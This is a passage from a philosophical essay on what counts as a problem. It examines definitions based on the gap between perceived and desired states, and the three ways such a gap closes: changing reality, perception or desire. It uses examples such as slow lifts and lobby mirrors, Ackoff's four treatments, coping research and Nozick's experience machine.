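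When a definition of a problem covers too much, the usual remedy is to add conditions. Three familiar ones, from Gene Agre's *The Concept of Problem* (1982) and G. F. Smith's *Towards a Heuristic Theory of Problem Structuring* (1988), are that the gap matters to somebody, that closing it is difficult, and that somebody may be able to close it. Smith was building a theory of how managers solve problems, which can reasonably leave out gaps that a manager would ignore, handle by routine or give up on, but a general definition has less reason to exclude them.

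### Wishes and trifles

A bookkeeper in Birmingham would like to live by the sea. She says so after every holiday and means it, but she has never looked at a house there and wouldn't leave her job for one. Birmingham is about as far from the sea as an English city gets, so the gap is large, but it still seems wrong to say she has a problem.

The threshold *θ* doesn't settle this by itself, because saying that her threshold for distance from the sea is very high only repeats that she ignores the distance. A useful condition needs some independent sign that the gap matters to her. The textbook chapter *What Is a Problem?* requires that someone believe the problem is worth solving, and borrows the phrase "felt need" from an earlier writer, Arlin. If a felt need must be an actual feeling, the condition is too strict, since an error in the books is a problem even for an accountant who corrects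 it calmly.

We can more easily check what someone would give up to close the gap. The elderly man gives up the time it takes to walk half a mile. The bookkeeper would accept a house by the sea if it were free and she could keep her present job and friends, but she would give up very little for it.

This test can go wrong with people who have lost hope. A tenant who has complained about damp for ten years may no longer think another letter is worth the stamp, even though she would spend a good deal on a remedy she believed would work. The test should therefore ask what someone would give up for a remedy that was certain to work, a change that doesn't affect the bookkeeper's answer.

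Trivial gaps, such as a picture hanging two millimetres off level, fall below *θ* and cause no trouble until many people share one. Suppose a million people fill in an online tax form with a needless question that takes ten seconds to answer. None of them would give up anything to avoid the question, but together they lose ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours. If a gap has to matter to somebody to be a problem, no one filling in the form has a problem. The gap becomes a problem only when someone, such as an official, adds up the time and minds the total.

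### Knowing the way already

For Duncker, a problem arises when someone has a goal and doesn't know how to reach it. *Problems, No Problems, Desires* (Meiert, 2016), a software engineer's blog post, similarly defines a problem as the lack of a known path from the present state to the desired one. If a light bulb fails and there is a spare in the cupboard, there is a gap but no problem.

People use the word "problem" more loosely in ordinary speech. Henriksen's *What's the Problem?* includes everyday problems that people notice and simply fix. A driver with a flat tyre on a wet night would say she had a problem even if she had changed a dozen tyres before. A landlord may know that more lifts would shorten the wait but be unable to pay for them. Difficulty, if it includes effort and expense as well as ignorance, fits these cases better than Duncker's condition does.

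Both versions give implausible results once we distinguish the stakeholder from the solver. The tenant with the leaking boiler has no idea how to repair it, but the engineer has repaired hundreds. If a problem exists only while the solver finds it difficult, the tenant's problem disappears when she rings the engineer, even though the gas is still in her flat. If the stakeholder must find it difficult instead, an engineer whose own boiler leaks has no problem, because she knows how to fix it.

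Duncker's own example shows the difficulty. By his condition, the problem is over once the doctor thinks of the weak rays, even though the patient still has the tumour.

Duncker was studying how people think, and the thinking does end once the doctor has found a method. But the patient wants to be rid of the tumour, and that gap closes later than the doctor's. Difficulty is best treated as relative to a particular solver, who may find the problem routine, laborious or baffling. Knowing it helps the stakeholder decide whom to call and estimate what the work may cost, but a problem that an expert finds easy is still a problem for the person who has it.

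### Hopeless gaps

A widower wants his wife to be alive. The gap matters to him more than anything else, and nobody can bring her back. Many people would say he has a sorrow rather than a problem, and they are right if a problem has to be soluble.

The trouble with this condition is that people often can't tell what is soluble. Greek mathematicians looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. If a problem must have a solution, mathematicians had worked for some two thousand years on something that was never a problem. Wantzel could reasonably be said to have solved the problem of *whether* a method existed, but the Greeks had set themselves a different problem, which was to find one.

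Requiring only that someone *believe* a solution is possible is no better. A disease would then stop being a problem when doctors gave up on it and become one again when researchers announced a promising drug. But researchers look for drugs to treat diseases that are already problems.

Solubility is a good reason to work on one problem before another, especially on a limited budget. But including it in the definition of a problem does harm, because a solver who fails can then declare that there was never a problem. It also makes people more likely to assume that only a change in the world can close a gap, when the gap depends just as much on what the person perceives and wants.

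### Problems in which nothing is wrong

So far the gap definition has covered too much, but in mathematics and science it seems to cover too little. The P versus NP problem in computer science is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Someone can work on it without disliking anything about computers or numbers, and without preferring one answer to the other.

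In *Scientific Problems and Constraints* (1978), the philosopher of science Thomas Nickles asks how far one can identify a problem with the constraints on its solution, meaning the conditions an answer has to satisfy. His example is the problem of blackbody radiation between 1859 and 1900, which is a good one because the constraints built up over forty years and physicists could write them down.

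In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff argued that the radiation inside a closed oven at a steady temperature doesn't depend on what the walls are made of. The energy *u* at each frequency *ν* therefore depends only on *ν* and the temperature *T*, and physicists wanted the formula. Wilhelm Wien later showed that it must have the form

*u*(*ν*, *T*) = *ν*³ × *f*(*ν*/*T*),

which leaves one unknown function *f* of the single quantity *x* = *ν*/*T*. Josef Stefan had already found that the total energy rises with the fourth power of the temperature. Every formula of Wien's form meets that constraint automatically, because adding up the energy over all frequencies gives

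∫ *u* d*ν* = *T*⁴ × ∫ *x*³ *f*(*x*) d*x*,

and the second integral is just a number. Wien's own proposal, *f*(*x*) = *a* e^(−*bx*), with *a* and *b* constant, agreed with measurements at high frequencies. In 1900, measurements at low frequencies showed the energy rising in proportion to *T*. Wien's *f* levels off at *a* when *x* is small, so it couldn't produce that rise. Max Planck proposed

*f*(*x*) = *a* / (e^(*bx*) − 1).

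When *x* is large, the 1 hardly matters and the formula is nearly Wien's. When *x* is small, *f* is close to *a*/(*bx*), and the energy is close to (*a*/*b*) × *ν*² × *T*, which is proportional to *T*, consistent with the measurements.

Physicists had a list of requirements for the formula, but no formula that met them all. They were not trying to change how ovens glow. The list also let them search for a formula they had never seen and recognise it when they found it.

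In *What is a Problem that We Might Solve It?*, Nickles (1981) sets out 33 criteria for a theory of problems and uses them to criticise the philosopher Larry Laudan's theory. Nickles then proposes that a problem consists of the constraints on its solution plus the demand that someone find one.

Duerr and Mills (2023), in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, build on Nickles but replace the demand with a question, such as how to explain a surprising observation. They also divide the constraints into two groups. The first, accepted background knowledge, limits the possible answers and partly determines which methods of reasoning count as sound. The second, more tentative hypotheses that the solver brings in and has to justify, narrows the answers to the right one. The question must be posed well enough for scientists to expect an answer to exist, a milder version of the solubility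 condition.

Duerr and Mills hold that a scientific discovery either solves a problem or poses one. Their examples include prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, which puzzled biologists because they spread without DNA or RNA. A biologist may welcome a discovery like that, just as a physicist may welcome a failed prediction.

### Who makes the demand

Demands usually come from somebody, so Nickles's account may depend on a person after all. *Problem Theory* (2014), a mathematical paper, offers a rough test of this because it more or less removes the demand and looks at what is left. It argues that every problem has a condition that determines whether something is a solution, and that "problem" and "set" are two names for the same thing because this condition picks out a set of solutions.

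If a problem is just its set of solutions, then the set of all left-handed dentists is a problem, even if no one is looking for a left-handed dentist. This definition also merges problems that mathematicians keep apart. Wantzel proved that ruler and compass can't double the volume of a cube or trisect every angle. Neither problem has a solution, so the definition treats them as the same problem. Including the constraints themselves, as Nickles does, separates the two, but a constraint without a demand is still only a description that something might fit.

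If the demand is a person's desire, the problem still involves a gap. Meiert says that the P versus NP problem consists only in our wanting a solution we don't know how to reach. The gap is between the present state, in which we don't know the answer, and the desired state, in which we do. The constraints describe *d*, since they determine what would satisfy the desire. On this reading, Nickles specifies a part of the gap definition that Gause and Weinberg left vague.

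The drawback of this repair is that it makes the definition harder to refute, which is partly why the definition survives the counterexample. The "things" in "things as desired" must now include the person's own knowledge. It is then hard to think of a demand that would not create a gap, because for any demand one can describe a state in which somebody has met it.

A rival view is that the demand belongs to science as a whole. Duerr and Mills quote the philosophers Meheus and Batens, who hold that problems exist at a point in history, within a body of knowledge and practice, whether or not anyone discovers them. Suppose an archive contains temperature readings that contradict an accepted theory, and nobody has compared the two. Meheus and Batens could say the problem is already there. But if physicists in general want their theories to fit the data, this is just a problem they haven't noticed.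 If there were no physicists and no one else cared, the readings would still contradict the theory, but it is hard to see who would be demanding anything.

The person who makes the demand need not be the one who works on the problem. *What Is a Problem?* points out that pupils often see no need to find the answers to their exercises, but their teachers do, so people normally call the exercises problems. The teacher already knows that 3 × 4 is 12, but she wants the pupil to be able to work it out. A pupil who copies the 12 from a neighbour satisfies every constraint on the answer but does nothing to close the teacher's gap.

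The solver can also add constraints that nobody asked for. According to *Perception of Problem Constraints*, past experience shapes which constraints people perceive in a new problem, partly through functional fixedness, the habit of seeing a thing only in its usual use. An engineer who has spent twenty years on lift motors may assume that the answer to a slow lift involves a motor. It makes more sense to count only the constraints that the stakeholder would insist on as part of the problem, and to treat the motor as the engineer's assumption. Otherwise, the engineer and a decorator working for the same landlord would have different problems to solve.

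### Needs that no one feels

The systems theorist Martin Zwick rejects the gap definition entirely in *Towards an Ontology of Problems* (1995). He argues that it is only about how people perceive and value things, and that it doesn't identify the conditions in the world that underlie the gaps or explain how they arise. He points out that other forms of life are also vulnerable to harm, so a theory of problems should cover the difficulties of all living things.

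One of Zwick's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by competing, whatever the other does. He blames the structure of the situation, which works against everyone in it. This explains well why some gaps persist, but it is a weak objection to the definition, because a definition of a problem doesn't have to explain how problems arise.

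His point about vulnerability is harder to answer. A newborn baby may have too little vitamin K, which blood needs in order to clot. The baby doesn't feel the deficiency and has no desires about vitamins. Asking what an informed baby would want doesn't help, because a person who understood blood clotting would not be a newborn. If the parents know about the deficiency, they have a problem, but the danger is to the baby and would be just as great if they knew nothing. A diseased tree in a forest that nobody visits is a harder case still, because it has no desires and nobody like a parent to want it to be healthy.

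Zwick would count such cases as problems, but his notion of a problem covers imperfection, decay and death in general. Every living thing would then have problems at every moment, and the word would no longer identify what anyone should work on. It seems better to call the baby's lack of vitamin K a *need*, meaning something a living thing must have to avoid harm, though a need can be more urgent than most problems.

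### Upkeep and opportunity

Nickols (2024), in *Glossary of Terms Used in Solution Engineering*, sorts goals by whether we have a condition and whether we want it. People try to achieve what they want and lack, and to eliminate what they have and don't want. Both goals start from a gap. But people also try to preserve what they have and want, and to avoid what they neither have nor want. For example, a town behind a sound sea wall is dry, and its residents want it to stay dry. There is no gap today, but the town's engineers still have plenty of work to do to keep it dry.

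The gap definition can cover upkeep if a person's view of how things are includes what they think is likely to happen. Suppose engineers foresee a flood in twenty years if nobody maintains a town's flood wall. The gap is then between that forecast and what the town wants. Somebody must actually hold the forecast, or every conceivable disaster would be a problem for everyone.

Opportunities raise the opposite worry, that there can be a gap without a problem. A café owner is content with her business until the shop next door becomes vacant and she wants to expand. What she has differs from what she would like, so by Gause and Weinberg's definition the vacant shop has given her a problem, though most people would call it an opportunity.

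The difference seems to be whether she can accept things as they are. She can accept her present café, though a larger one would be better, but not a leaking roof. One could therefore use two desired states, the least she would accept and the best she hopes for, and speak of a problem only when things fall below the minimum. But that minimum changes easily. A consultant can tell her that she is losing customers to the café across the road, and an opportunity she could have ignored becomes a problem she feels she must solve. The minimum also doesn't show where effort should go, since a larger café may be worth more to her than a dry roof.

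Opportunities, like other problems, are gaps that a solver might work to close, so it is simpler to treat them as a kind of problem and ask separately whether the stakeholder could tolerate the current situation.

### A working definition

A stakeholder has a *problem* when the situation they perceive falls short of the one they want, and they would give something up for a remedy that was certain to work. A situation includes what the stakeholder knows and what they think will happen. In symbols, this is still *g*(*p*, *d*) > *θ*, but now the stakeholder's willingness to give something up determines *θ*.

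Of the three added conditions, only significance remains. Difficulty and solubility depend on who is solving the problem and when, so both can change while the stakeholder's situation stays the same. Nickles's constraints also remain, as the description of *d*, and the demand is the stakeholder's desire.

This definition excludes unnoticed problems, even though we call them problems. They require a separate check against how things actually are, and so do the needs of babies and trees. The definition also excludes the hours lost on the tax form unless somebody minds the total.

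The definition works least well for people who have stopped wanting what they lack, or never wanted it. A tenant who has given up complaining about the damp but still wants a dry flat has a problem under this definition. Her neighbour has the same cough, but he grew up in damp rooms and thinks all flats are like this. If he has never wanted a dry flat, then by this definition he has no problem with the damp, however much good a dry flat would do him.

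## Three ways a problem can go away: changing reality, perception or desire

The tenant's problem would go away if her landlord dried out the walls, if somebody convinced her that they were already dry, or if she stopped wanting a dry flat. Her neighbour with the cough has never wanted one. The definition allows all three changes, because it requires only that the situation she perceives no longer fall short of the one she wants.

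According to *A Holistic View of Problem Solving*, a management article critical of purely scientific approaches, people have solved a problem when the present and desired situations they perceive become the same. This definition leaves open which of the two has to change.

### Deriving the three ways

Since *p* = *o*(*w*), the condition for having a problem becomes

*g*(*o*(*w*), *d*) > *θ*.

The gap depends on *w*, *o* and *d*, so there are three ways to close it. Reality can change, which changes the perceived state. Perception can change while reality stays the same. Or the desire can change until the perceived state satisfies it.

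In the earlier example, the tenant of Brontosaurus Tower waits four minutes for a lift, thinks she has waited six, wants to wait one at most, and tolerates a gap of two minutes. Suppose she always overestimates a wait by half. Her problem goes away once the wait feels like three minutes or less, so the landlord can solve it with lifts that arrive within two minutes.

If the lifts still take four minutes, she would have to underestimate the wait by a minute, not just judge it correctly. If neither the lifts nor her sense of time changes, she would have to become content with a four-minute wait. Combining changes allows each one to be smaller. For example, she would have no problem if the wait fell to three minutes and she judged it correctly.

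### Sorting the responses to the slow lifts

Most of the remedies Gause and Weinberg list for the tower change reality, for example by speeding up the lifts or offering more services on each floor. Their list for the landlord also includes two ways to try to change what the tenants want. He could convince them that slow lifts make the tower a pleasantly leisurely place to work, or he could post walking times and calorie counts along the stairs to convince them that they need exercise.

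The calorie notices change desires less than they seem to. A tenant who takes the stairs after reading one probably wanted to be healthy already, and has learned that taking the stairs can help. She wanted the lift as a means to an end, and that desire gave way when her beliefs about the stairs changed. Persuading her to enjoy a leisurely morning is more ambitious, because she would have to stop minding the lost time.

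A remedy that changes reality can still change the wrong part of it. For *Your Lift Journey* (2016), Bird, Peters and colleagues surveyed 278 people online about animated lift journeys. In one question, people chose between three journeys that each took a minute in total, with a wait of 2, 15 or 30 seconds before the lift came. Only 13 percent chose the two-second wait, and the rest split evenly between the other two. About two thirds of those who chose the 15-second wait then turned down a journey that was ten seconds shorter overall but began with a 30-second wait.

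The respondents also disliked stops on the way more than they disliked waiting. An engineer who shortened the average wait by making the lifts stop more often might leave passengers less happy. The survey is only a rough guide, since people watching an animation aren't late for anything, but the researchers note that very little empirical work has been done on how people experience lifts.

### The mirrors in the lobby

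The best-known way to change the tenants' perception is to put mirrors in the lobby. The story has many versions besides Dunn's. In his management book *Re-Creating the Corporation* (1999), the systems theorist Russell Ackoff credits the idea to a young psychologist in the building's personnel department. The psychologist thinks people are bored and suggests mirrors so that they can look at themselves and, discreetly, at one another. Some tenants then congratulate the management on the improved service.

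Other versions change the building and the person credited. Maister (1985), in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, repeats one about the guests of a hotel group. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare place the event in New York in 1955 and credit a consultant who was a friend of Ackoff's. In the 99% Invisible radio programme *Queue Theory and Design*, the queueing researcher Richard Larson says that Ackoff sent a research assistant to New York, who tried the mirrors in one building and watched for a month. Ackoff gives himself no part in the events in his own account. According to Gulf News' *What drives us crazy about waiting in line*, a reprint from the Washington Post, it isn't clear whether the story is real or a parable. None of these versions gives the number of complaints before and after, so the story is poor evidence for the idea it illustrates.

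It is also hard to say what the mirrors changed. If the tenants wanted a shorter wait, the mirrors only made the wait seem shorter. But if they wanted something to do while they waited, as the psychologist thought, the mirrors changed reality, because the lobby was no longer boring. *Are You Solving the Right Problems?* (Wedell-Wedellsborg, 2017) uses the story to teach managers to look for other ways of describing a problem. Wedell-Wedellsborg says the mirrors don't solve the stated problem, since the lift is no faster, but give a different way of understanding it.

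On either reading, the mirrors changed reality for the landlord, because the letters were part of his actual state. So before classifying a response as one of the three ways, one has to say whose problem it is and what that person wants.

### Evidence that waits can feel different

Better evidence comes from a walk-in clinic that Maister studied himself. The clinic started having a nurse meet each patient, record their name and symptoms, and decide whether they needed a doctor or a nurse practitioner. This did not shorten the time before treatment, but in surveys the patients said they were pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister thinks this is because people waiting for their first contact with a service worry that the staff have forgotten them. He gives no figures for the clinic.

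Isegoria's *Waiting is torture*, a blog post about queues, repeats an often-quoted figure that people overestimate their waits by 36 percent on average. If that is right, a four-minute wait feels like almost five and a half minutes, and judging time accurately would shorten the perceived wait by about a quarter. To shorten it further, a landlord would have to make people underestimate the wait.

The same post describes an airport where passengers complained about waiting for their luggage. The airport made the walk to the carousel six times as long, and the complaints almost disappeared. Passengers now spent more of the wait walking instead of standing, and time spent walking feels shorter. People who have difficulty walking might not consider this an improvement.

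*The Labor Illusion* (2011), by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School, reports five controlled experiments on what people see while they wait, using simulated travel and dating websites. In one, people searched for a flight and waited between ten seconds and a minute. Some saw only a progress bar. Others saw which airlines' sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had found so far. The results were the same, but people who saw the search in progress rated the service as more valuable. Under some conditions, people preferred a site that made them wait and showed its work to one that gave identical results at once.

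Because Buell and Norton controlled the wait, their experiments can separate its length from its effect, which the lift story can't. People seem to have valued the service more because they thought it was making an effort for them. Their perception of the service improved, but the experiments don't show that the wait felt shorter. The display did not help a dating site whose matches were poor. The simulated travel site only appeared to search airlines, which raises the question of when a change in perception is legitimate.

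### What the three ways leave out

Writers who start from Gause and Weinberg's definition don't always list the same three ways. stdlib's *Three ways to solve problems*, a summary of a blog post by Andreas Fragner, lists moving the world, shifting one's perception and adjusting the goal. 42point2's *Three Approaches to Problem-Solving Based on Gerald Weinberg's Definition* lists changing the perceived state, changing the desired state, and deciding that the difference doesn't matter. The second list combines changing reality and changing perception, because either can change the perceived state. It also accounts for the threshold *θ*, which Fragner's list leaves out.

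Neither list includes the possibility that the person with the problem goes away, or that something stops the complaint from arriving. The table shows what each possibility does in Brontosaurus Tower.

| What happens | What changes | The tenant's gap | Letters reaching the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord installs faster lifts | *w*, and *p* with it | closes, if she notices | stop |
| The landlord hangs mirrors | *o*, and so *p* | closes, if the wait feels short enough | stop |
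| The tenant comes to like slow mornings | *d* | closes | stop |
| The tenant stops minding the wait much | *θ* | stays, but below her threshold | stop |
| The tenant moves out | who is in the building | depends on the lifts where she goes | stop |
| A secretary throws her letters away | *f* | stays | stop |

Gause and Weinberg describe ignoring a problem as turning down one's sensitivity to it. This raises the threshold *θ*, and it removes the tenant's problem if she would no longer give anything up for faster lifts. A tenant who has only lost hope of getting them also stops writing letters, but her threshold hasn't changed, so she still has the problem. Both tenants are silent, but the landlord could tell them apart by offering each an office with a fast lift at a slightly higher rent.

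Ignoring somebody else's problem doesn't make it go away. If Mr Diplodocus learns to put up with thirty letters a week, he has raised his threshold and no longer has a problem, but the tenants still have theirs.

Removing the person is a less clear case. A tenant who moves to a building with quick lifts has solved her problem in an ordinary way, by changing the part of reality she cares about. If the landlord evicts her instead, she no longer waits in his lobby, but she has lost an office she may have wanted to keep. If she dies, there is no perceived or desired state left to compare. Nobody has the problem any more, but it would be odd to say that anyone had solved it, since no desire was satisfied.

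People can also leave the part of a situation that bothers them. Bird and colleagues cite a study in which a researcher programmed a lift's doors to close more slowly, and significantly more people took the stairs. A landlord who counted only the people in the lobby might conclude that fewer people had a problem with the lifts.

The secretary with the wastepaper basket removes only the signal. The landlord could do the same by charging for each complaint or refusing to renew the leases of people who write. The last column of the table is the same in every row, so he can't tell from his post what he has done for the tenants. A machine that learned from the letters alone would have the same difficulty.

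### Ackoff's four treatments

Ackoff sorted responses to problems differently. *Absolution* is ignoring a problem and hoping it goes away. *Resolution* is getting a good enough outcome, usually by relying on experience and common sense. *Solution* is finding the best possible outcome, or coming close to it, through experiment and calculation. *Dissolution* is redesigning the system that has the problem, or its surroundings, so that the problem can't arise and the system can do better in future than its best today.

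He illustrates all four with General Electric's refrigerators in the 1950s. The company made every model in two versions, with the door hinged on the left or on the right. The share of customers buying each version varied by place and over time, so shops often ran out of one and had too many of the other. Most customers wouldn't wait for the version they wanted and were inclined to buy another brand. The company ignored the problem for years, and it got worse. Then it asked salesmen to forecast sales of each version, but their forecasts were often badly wrong. Statistical forecasts were better but still not good enough. Finally, engineers designed a door that could be hinged on either side, so the company no longer needed separate forecasts.

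All four responses leave the company's perception and desire unchanged. Throughout, it wanted the right refrigerator in stock and knew when it didn't have it. Ackoff's terms describe how thoroughly someone deals with a problem, whereas the three ways describe whether reality, perception or desire changes, so the two schemes can be combined. Absolution can involve any of the three, because the facts, someone's view of them or their wishes may change while they wait. Ackoff grants that absolution sometimes works. He thinks managers like it because it is harder to blame them for what they failed to do than for what they did.

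People often resolve a problem by changing both the situation and what they want from it. In stdlib's summary, Fragner's example of changing the goal is a new company that settles for a "good enough" accounting system so it can concentrate on growth. The company improves its accounts a little and lowers its standard a little, until the accounts meet it. Whether this counts as solving the problem or giving up on part of it depends on what the founders originally wanted from their accounts.

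Ackoff considered dissolution the best of the four. In *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, published in The Systems Thinker, he listed obvious truths he had found to be false, including the belief that solving a problem is the best thing one can do with it. In a 1993 article published by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, he explained that solving a problem changes the effects of its causes, while dissolving it eliminates the causes. His simplest example is the matchbook. Manufacturers used to print "Close Cover Before Striking" on the front so that a stray spark wouldn't light the remaining matches. Later they moved the striking strip to the back, which made the warning unnecessary.

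Ackoff also says the mirrors dissolved the lift problem, but they fit his definition poorly. The refrigerator door removed the need to guess, and the striking strip removed most of the danger. The mirrors relieved boredom but left in place the slow lifts that made people stand in the lobby. A tenant who didn't care for mirrors would still have the same problem, whereas a customer would get the right refrigerator door without caring how it worked. The mirrors dissolved the problem only if the problem was boredom, and Ackoff simply accepts the psychologist's claim that it was.

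### Changing oneself instead of the world

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught in the first and second centuries, recommended changing one's desires. He told his students to wish for events to happen as they actually happen, rather than as the students wanted. He also taught that people are upset by their judgements about events, rather than by the events themselves. He gave death as an example, and said that Socrates would have found it terrible if it were terrible in itself.

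In this second teaching, Epictetus's advice is mostly about desire (*d*), though it sounds like advice to change one's perception. To judge death terrible is largely to want very much not to die. That isn't a mistake about the facts, as it is to estimate a four-minute wait at six minutes. Someone who gave up the judgement would know as much about death as before but would want something different.

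Descartes adopted a similar rule in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), resolving to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He reasoned that only our thoughts are entirely in our power. Once we have done our best with everything else, whatever we still lack is impossible for us, and we can learn to want it no more than we want bodies made of diamond or wings like a bird's. The rule therefore lets us try to change the world first. The widower who wants his wife to be alive can't bring her back, so the rule would be most useful to him, but he would also find it hardest to follow.

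Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) later turned this contrast into a psychological theory in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*. They used *primary control* for bringing one's surroundings into line with one's wishes, and *secondary control* for bringing oneself into line with one's surroundings. They argued that psychologists had often interpreted passive or withdrawn behaviour as giving up on control, when the person might be seeking secondary control.

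They describe four forms of it. People can predict events to avoid disappointment, trust in luck, identify with someone more powerful, or look for a meaning that helps them accept what happens. Predicting the worst changes what the man with chronic back pain expects but not what he wants, so his gap stays the same. Finding a meaning in the pain might change what he wants, or it might only make the same gap easier to live with.

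The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman drew a related distinction in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) between *problem-focused coping*, which deals with the source of the stress, and *emotion-focused coping*, which deals with the distress it causes. A tenant with a damp flat is using problem-focused coping if she buys a dehumidifier, and emotion-focused coping if she tells herself that the flat is at least cheap or goes for a run to calm down.

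Thinking about the low rent may narrow the gap by making her more willing to accept the damp. After the run, she may feel better but still know exactly how damp the flat is and want a dry one as much as ever. Distress can prompt people to write letters and buy dehumidifiers, so someone who relieves only the distress may remove a signal of the problem without solving it. The woman with the leaking boiler would do this if she took a painkiller for her headache.

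### Which kind of coping helps

People seldom use just one kind of coping. In a 1980 study by Folkman and Lazarus, 100 middle-aged people described about 1,300 stressful events over a year, and they used both kinds in 98 percent of those events. They did more problem-focused coping at work and when they thought something could be done, and more emotion-focused coping over their health and when they thought they had to accept the situation.

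Many psychologists concluded that people do best when they match their coping to the situation, dealing with the source of stress when they can control it and with their feelings when they can't. Cheng, Lau and Chan (2014) tested a broader version of this idea in *Coping Flexibility and Psychological Adjustment to Stressful Life Changes*, a meta-analysis of 329 samples with almost 59,000 participants. People who coped more flexibly were better adjusted, with an average correlation of 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Flexibility therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between people in how well they were doing.

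This is modest support for matching. The studies defined flexibility in several ways, and only some checked whether the coping suited how much control people had. A correlation also doesn't show which came first, as it may be easier to be flexible when life is going well.

Emotion-focused coping may look worse than it is because of how researchers have measured it. Annette Stanton and her colleagues pointed out in 1994 that questionnaires often counted statements such as "I get upset" as emotion-focused coping. People who agree with that statement are upset by definition, so this kind of coping was bound to appear linked to distress.

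The advice to match is also hard to follow, because people have to know what they can control. The tenant who gave up on the damp after ten years of letters may have been sensible, if her landlord was never going to act. But the council might have forced him to fix it a month later.

### How one change leads to another

A change in one of *w*, *o*, *d* and *θ* can change the others. Suppose the landlord halves the wait to two minutes. The tenant thinks it is three, so her gap falls to two minutes and she no longer has a problem. After a year of shorter waits, she comes to feel that nobody should have to wait more than half a minute. Her gap is now two and a half minutes, and she has a problem again, although the lifts have not slowed down.

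If an improvement of size Δ raises what someone wants by *k* × Δ, the gap shrinks by only (1 − *k*) × Δ. It shrinks by the full improvement when *k* is 0 and not at all when *k* is 1. In the 1970s, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag and his colleagues estimated something like *k* for income by asking households how much money they would need to call their income good or sufficient. Households with 10 percent more income gave figures roughly 6 percent higher. By that estimate, higher standards cancel more than half the benefit of a rise in income. However, the estimate compares different households, and those that earn more may have had higher standards all along.

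An improvement can also change reality in ways that undo it. Mr Diplodocus has empty floors to let, and faster lifts would help him fill them. The new tenants would use the lifts too, so everyone would wait longer.

Changing what a few people want can solve a problem for many others. If the calorie notices persuade people on the lower floors to walk, those going to the seventieth have more room and a shorter wait, even though their own desires haven't changed.

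Attempts to change perception often change expectations instead, or as well. Maister mentions restaurants that tell customers to expect a longer wait than they will probably have, so that they are pleased to sit down early. Disney has done this at its theme parks, according to research by Larson that Gulf News describes. Visitors who are told to expect an hour's wait and get on the ride after 45 minutes feel ahead of schedule. But regular visitors can learn that the posted times are too long and start to subtract fifteen minutes, so the 45-minute wait is then just what they expected.

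Changing a perception can also prevent a change in reality. Once the mirrors are up and the letters have stopped, the landlord has no reason to spend money on the lifts. Suppose he then rents out the remaining floors and the wait grows from four minutes to eight. The tenants may not write at first, because they have something to look at and the wait has grown gradually. By the time they do, the building is full, and new shafts would have to go through occupied offices.

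## When changing a perception or a desire counts as a solution

Mr Diplodocus could also stop the letters by hanging a slow clock in the lobby. If the tenants wait four minutes for a lift but the clock shows only three, a tenant who tolerates three minutes no longer has a problem. If the wait really is three minutes but she thinks it is longer, an accurate clock closes the gap in the same way. Yet most people would say she was deceived in the first case and reassured in the second.

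### Correcting a mistake and hiding a fault

When the accurate clock goes up, she learns that the gap measured from the actual state, *g*(*w*, *d*), is already within her tolerance. The slow clock leaves that gap too large and stops her from noticing it. Reassurance therefore removes a phantom problem, while deception turns an ordinary problem into an unnoticed one. Deception can leave her worse off than before, because she stops looking for a remedy. For example, the woman with the leaking boiler will go back to bed if her landlord persuades her that her alarm is faulty.

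He can do this without saying anything false. If the alarm's battery is low, he could tell her so and leave out the leak. To test for deception, we therefore have to check what she ends up believing about the air. Whether he has checked the air also matters. A landlord who says the air is fine without checking may be right, but he would have said the same if there were a leak, so his word gives her no reason to feel safe.

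The travel website in Buell and Norton's experiments, which only appeared to search the airlines' sites, is harder to judge. The simulated search didn't change the choice of flights for someone who wanted a flight, but it gave someone who wanted a thorough search the false impression that they had got one.

### Wanting it to be so and wanting it to feel so

Whether changing a perception solves a problem depends on what the person wanted. Mirrors in the lobby make waiting for a slow elevator less boring, but a tenant who wants to be at her desk by nine will be just as late. Many tenants probably want both to be entertained and to be on time, so the mirrors solve part of their problem.

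One way to tell these desires apart is to explain to the person what caused the change. A tenant who learns that the landlord put up the mirrors to keep her amused may be annoyed, but she still isn't bored. If she learns that the clock is slow, her problem comes back. The check isn't perfect. A patient who took a sugar pill for a headache wanted only to feel better, and did, but learning what was in the pill might bring the headache back.

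Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, proposed a more extreme test: a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They choose their experiences two years at a time, and in the tank they think everything is really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't any sort of person. And many of them want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

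Someone in the tank who believes she has written a great novel perceives exactly what she wants, so she has no problem by Gause and Weinberg's definition. But if she wanted to actually write the novel, she has a large problem that she hasn't noticed.

Agheli's *An Intentionalist Refutation of the Experience Machine Debate* reports that many critics think people refuse the machine only because they are used to their present lives. This objection has less force against an example Nozick added in 1989. Few parents would want a child's happiness to rest on undetected deceptions, with critics mocking the child's work in secret and a partner hiding affairs. Such a life would seem ordinary to the person living it, so the parents can't be rejecting it because it is strange. Nozick explains that such a person doesn't just want to take pleasure in things like critics' respect and a partner's fidelity,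 but "wants them to be so".

Philosophers usually think Nozick's experience machine refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, but poses no problem for theories based on desire. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions this interpretation. Nozick himself gives a reason to doubt it, since he holds that contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it. If someone wanted only experiences, the machine would close every gap between what she had and what she wanted, but Nozick would still think she was missing something.

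Conversely, the world can change as someone wants without that person ever finding out. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. He finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, so he rejects the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires is good for that person. He also considers a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. These include the desire not to be deceived, so on this theory deception is bad for people even if they never discover it.

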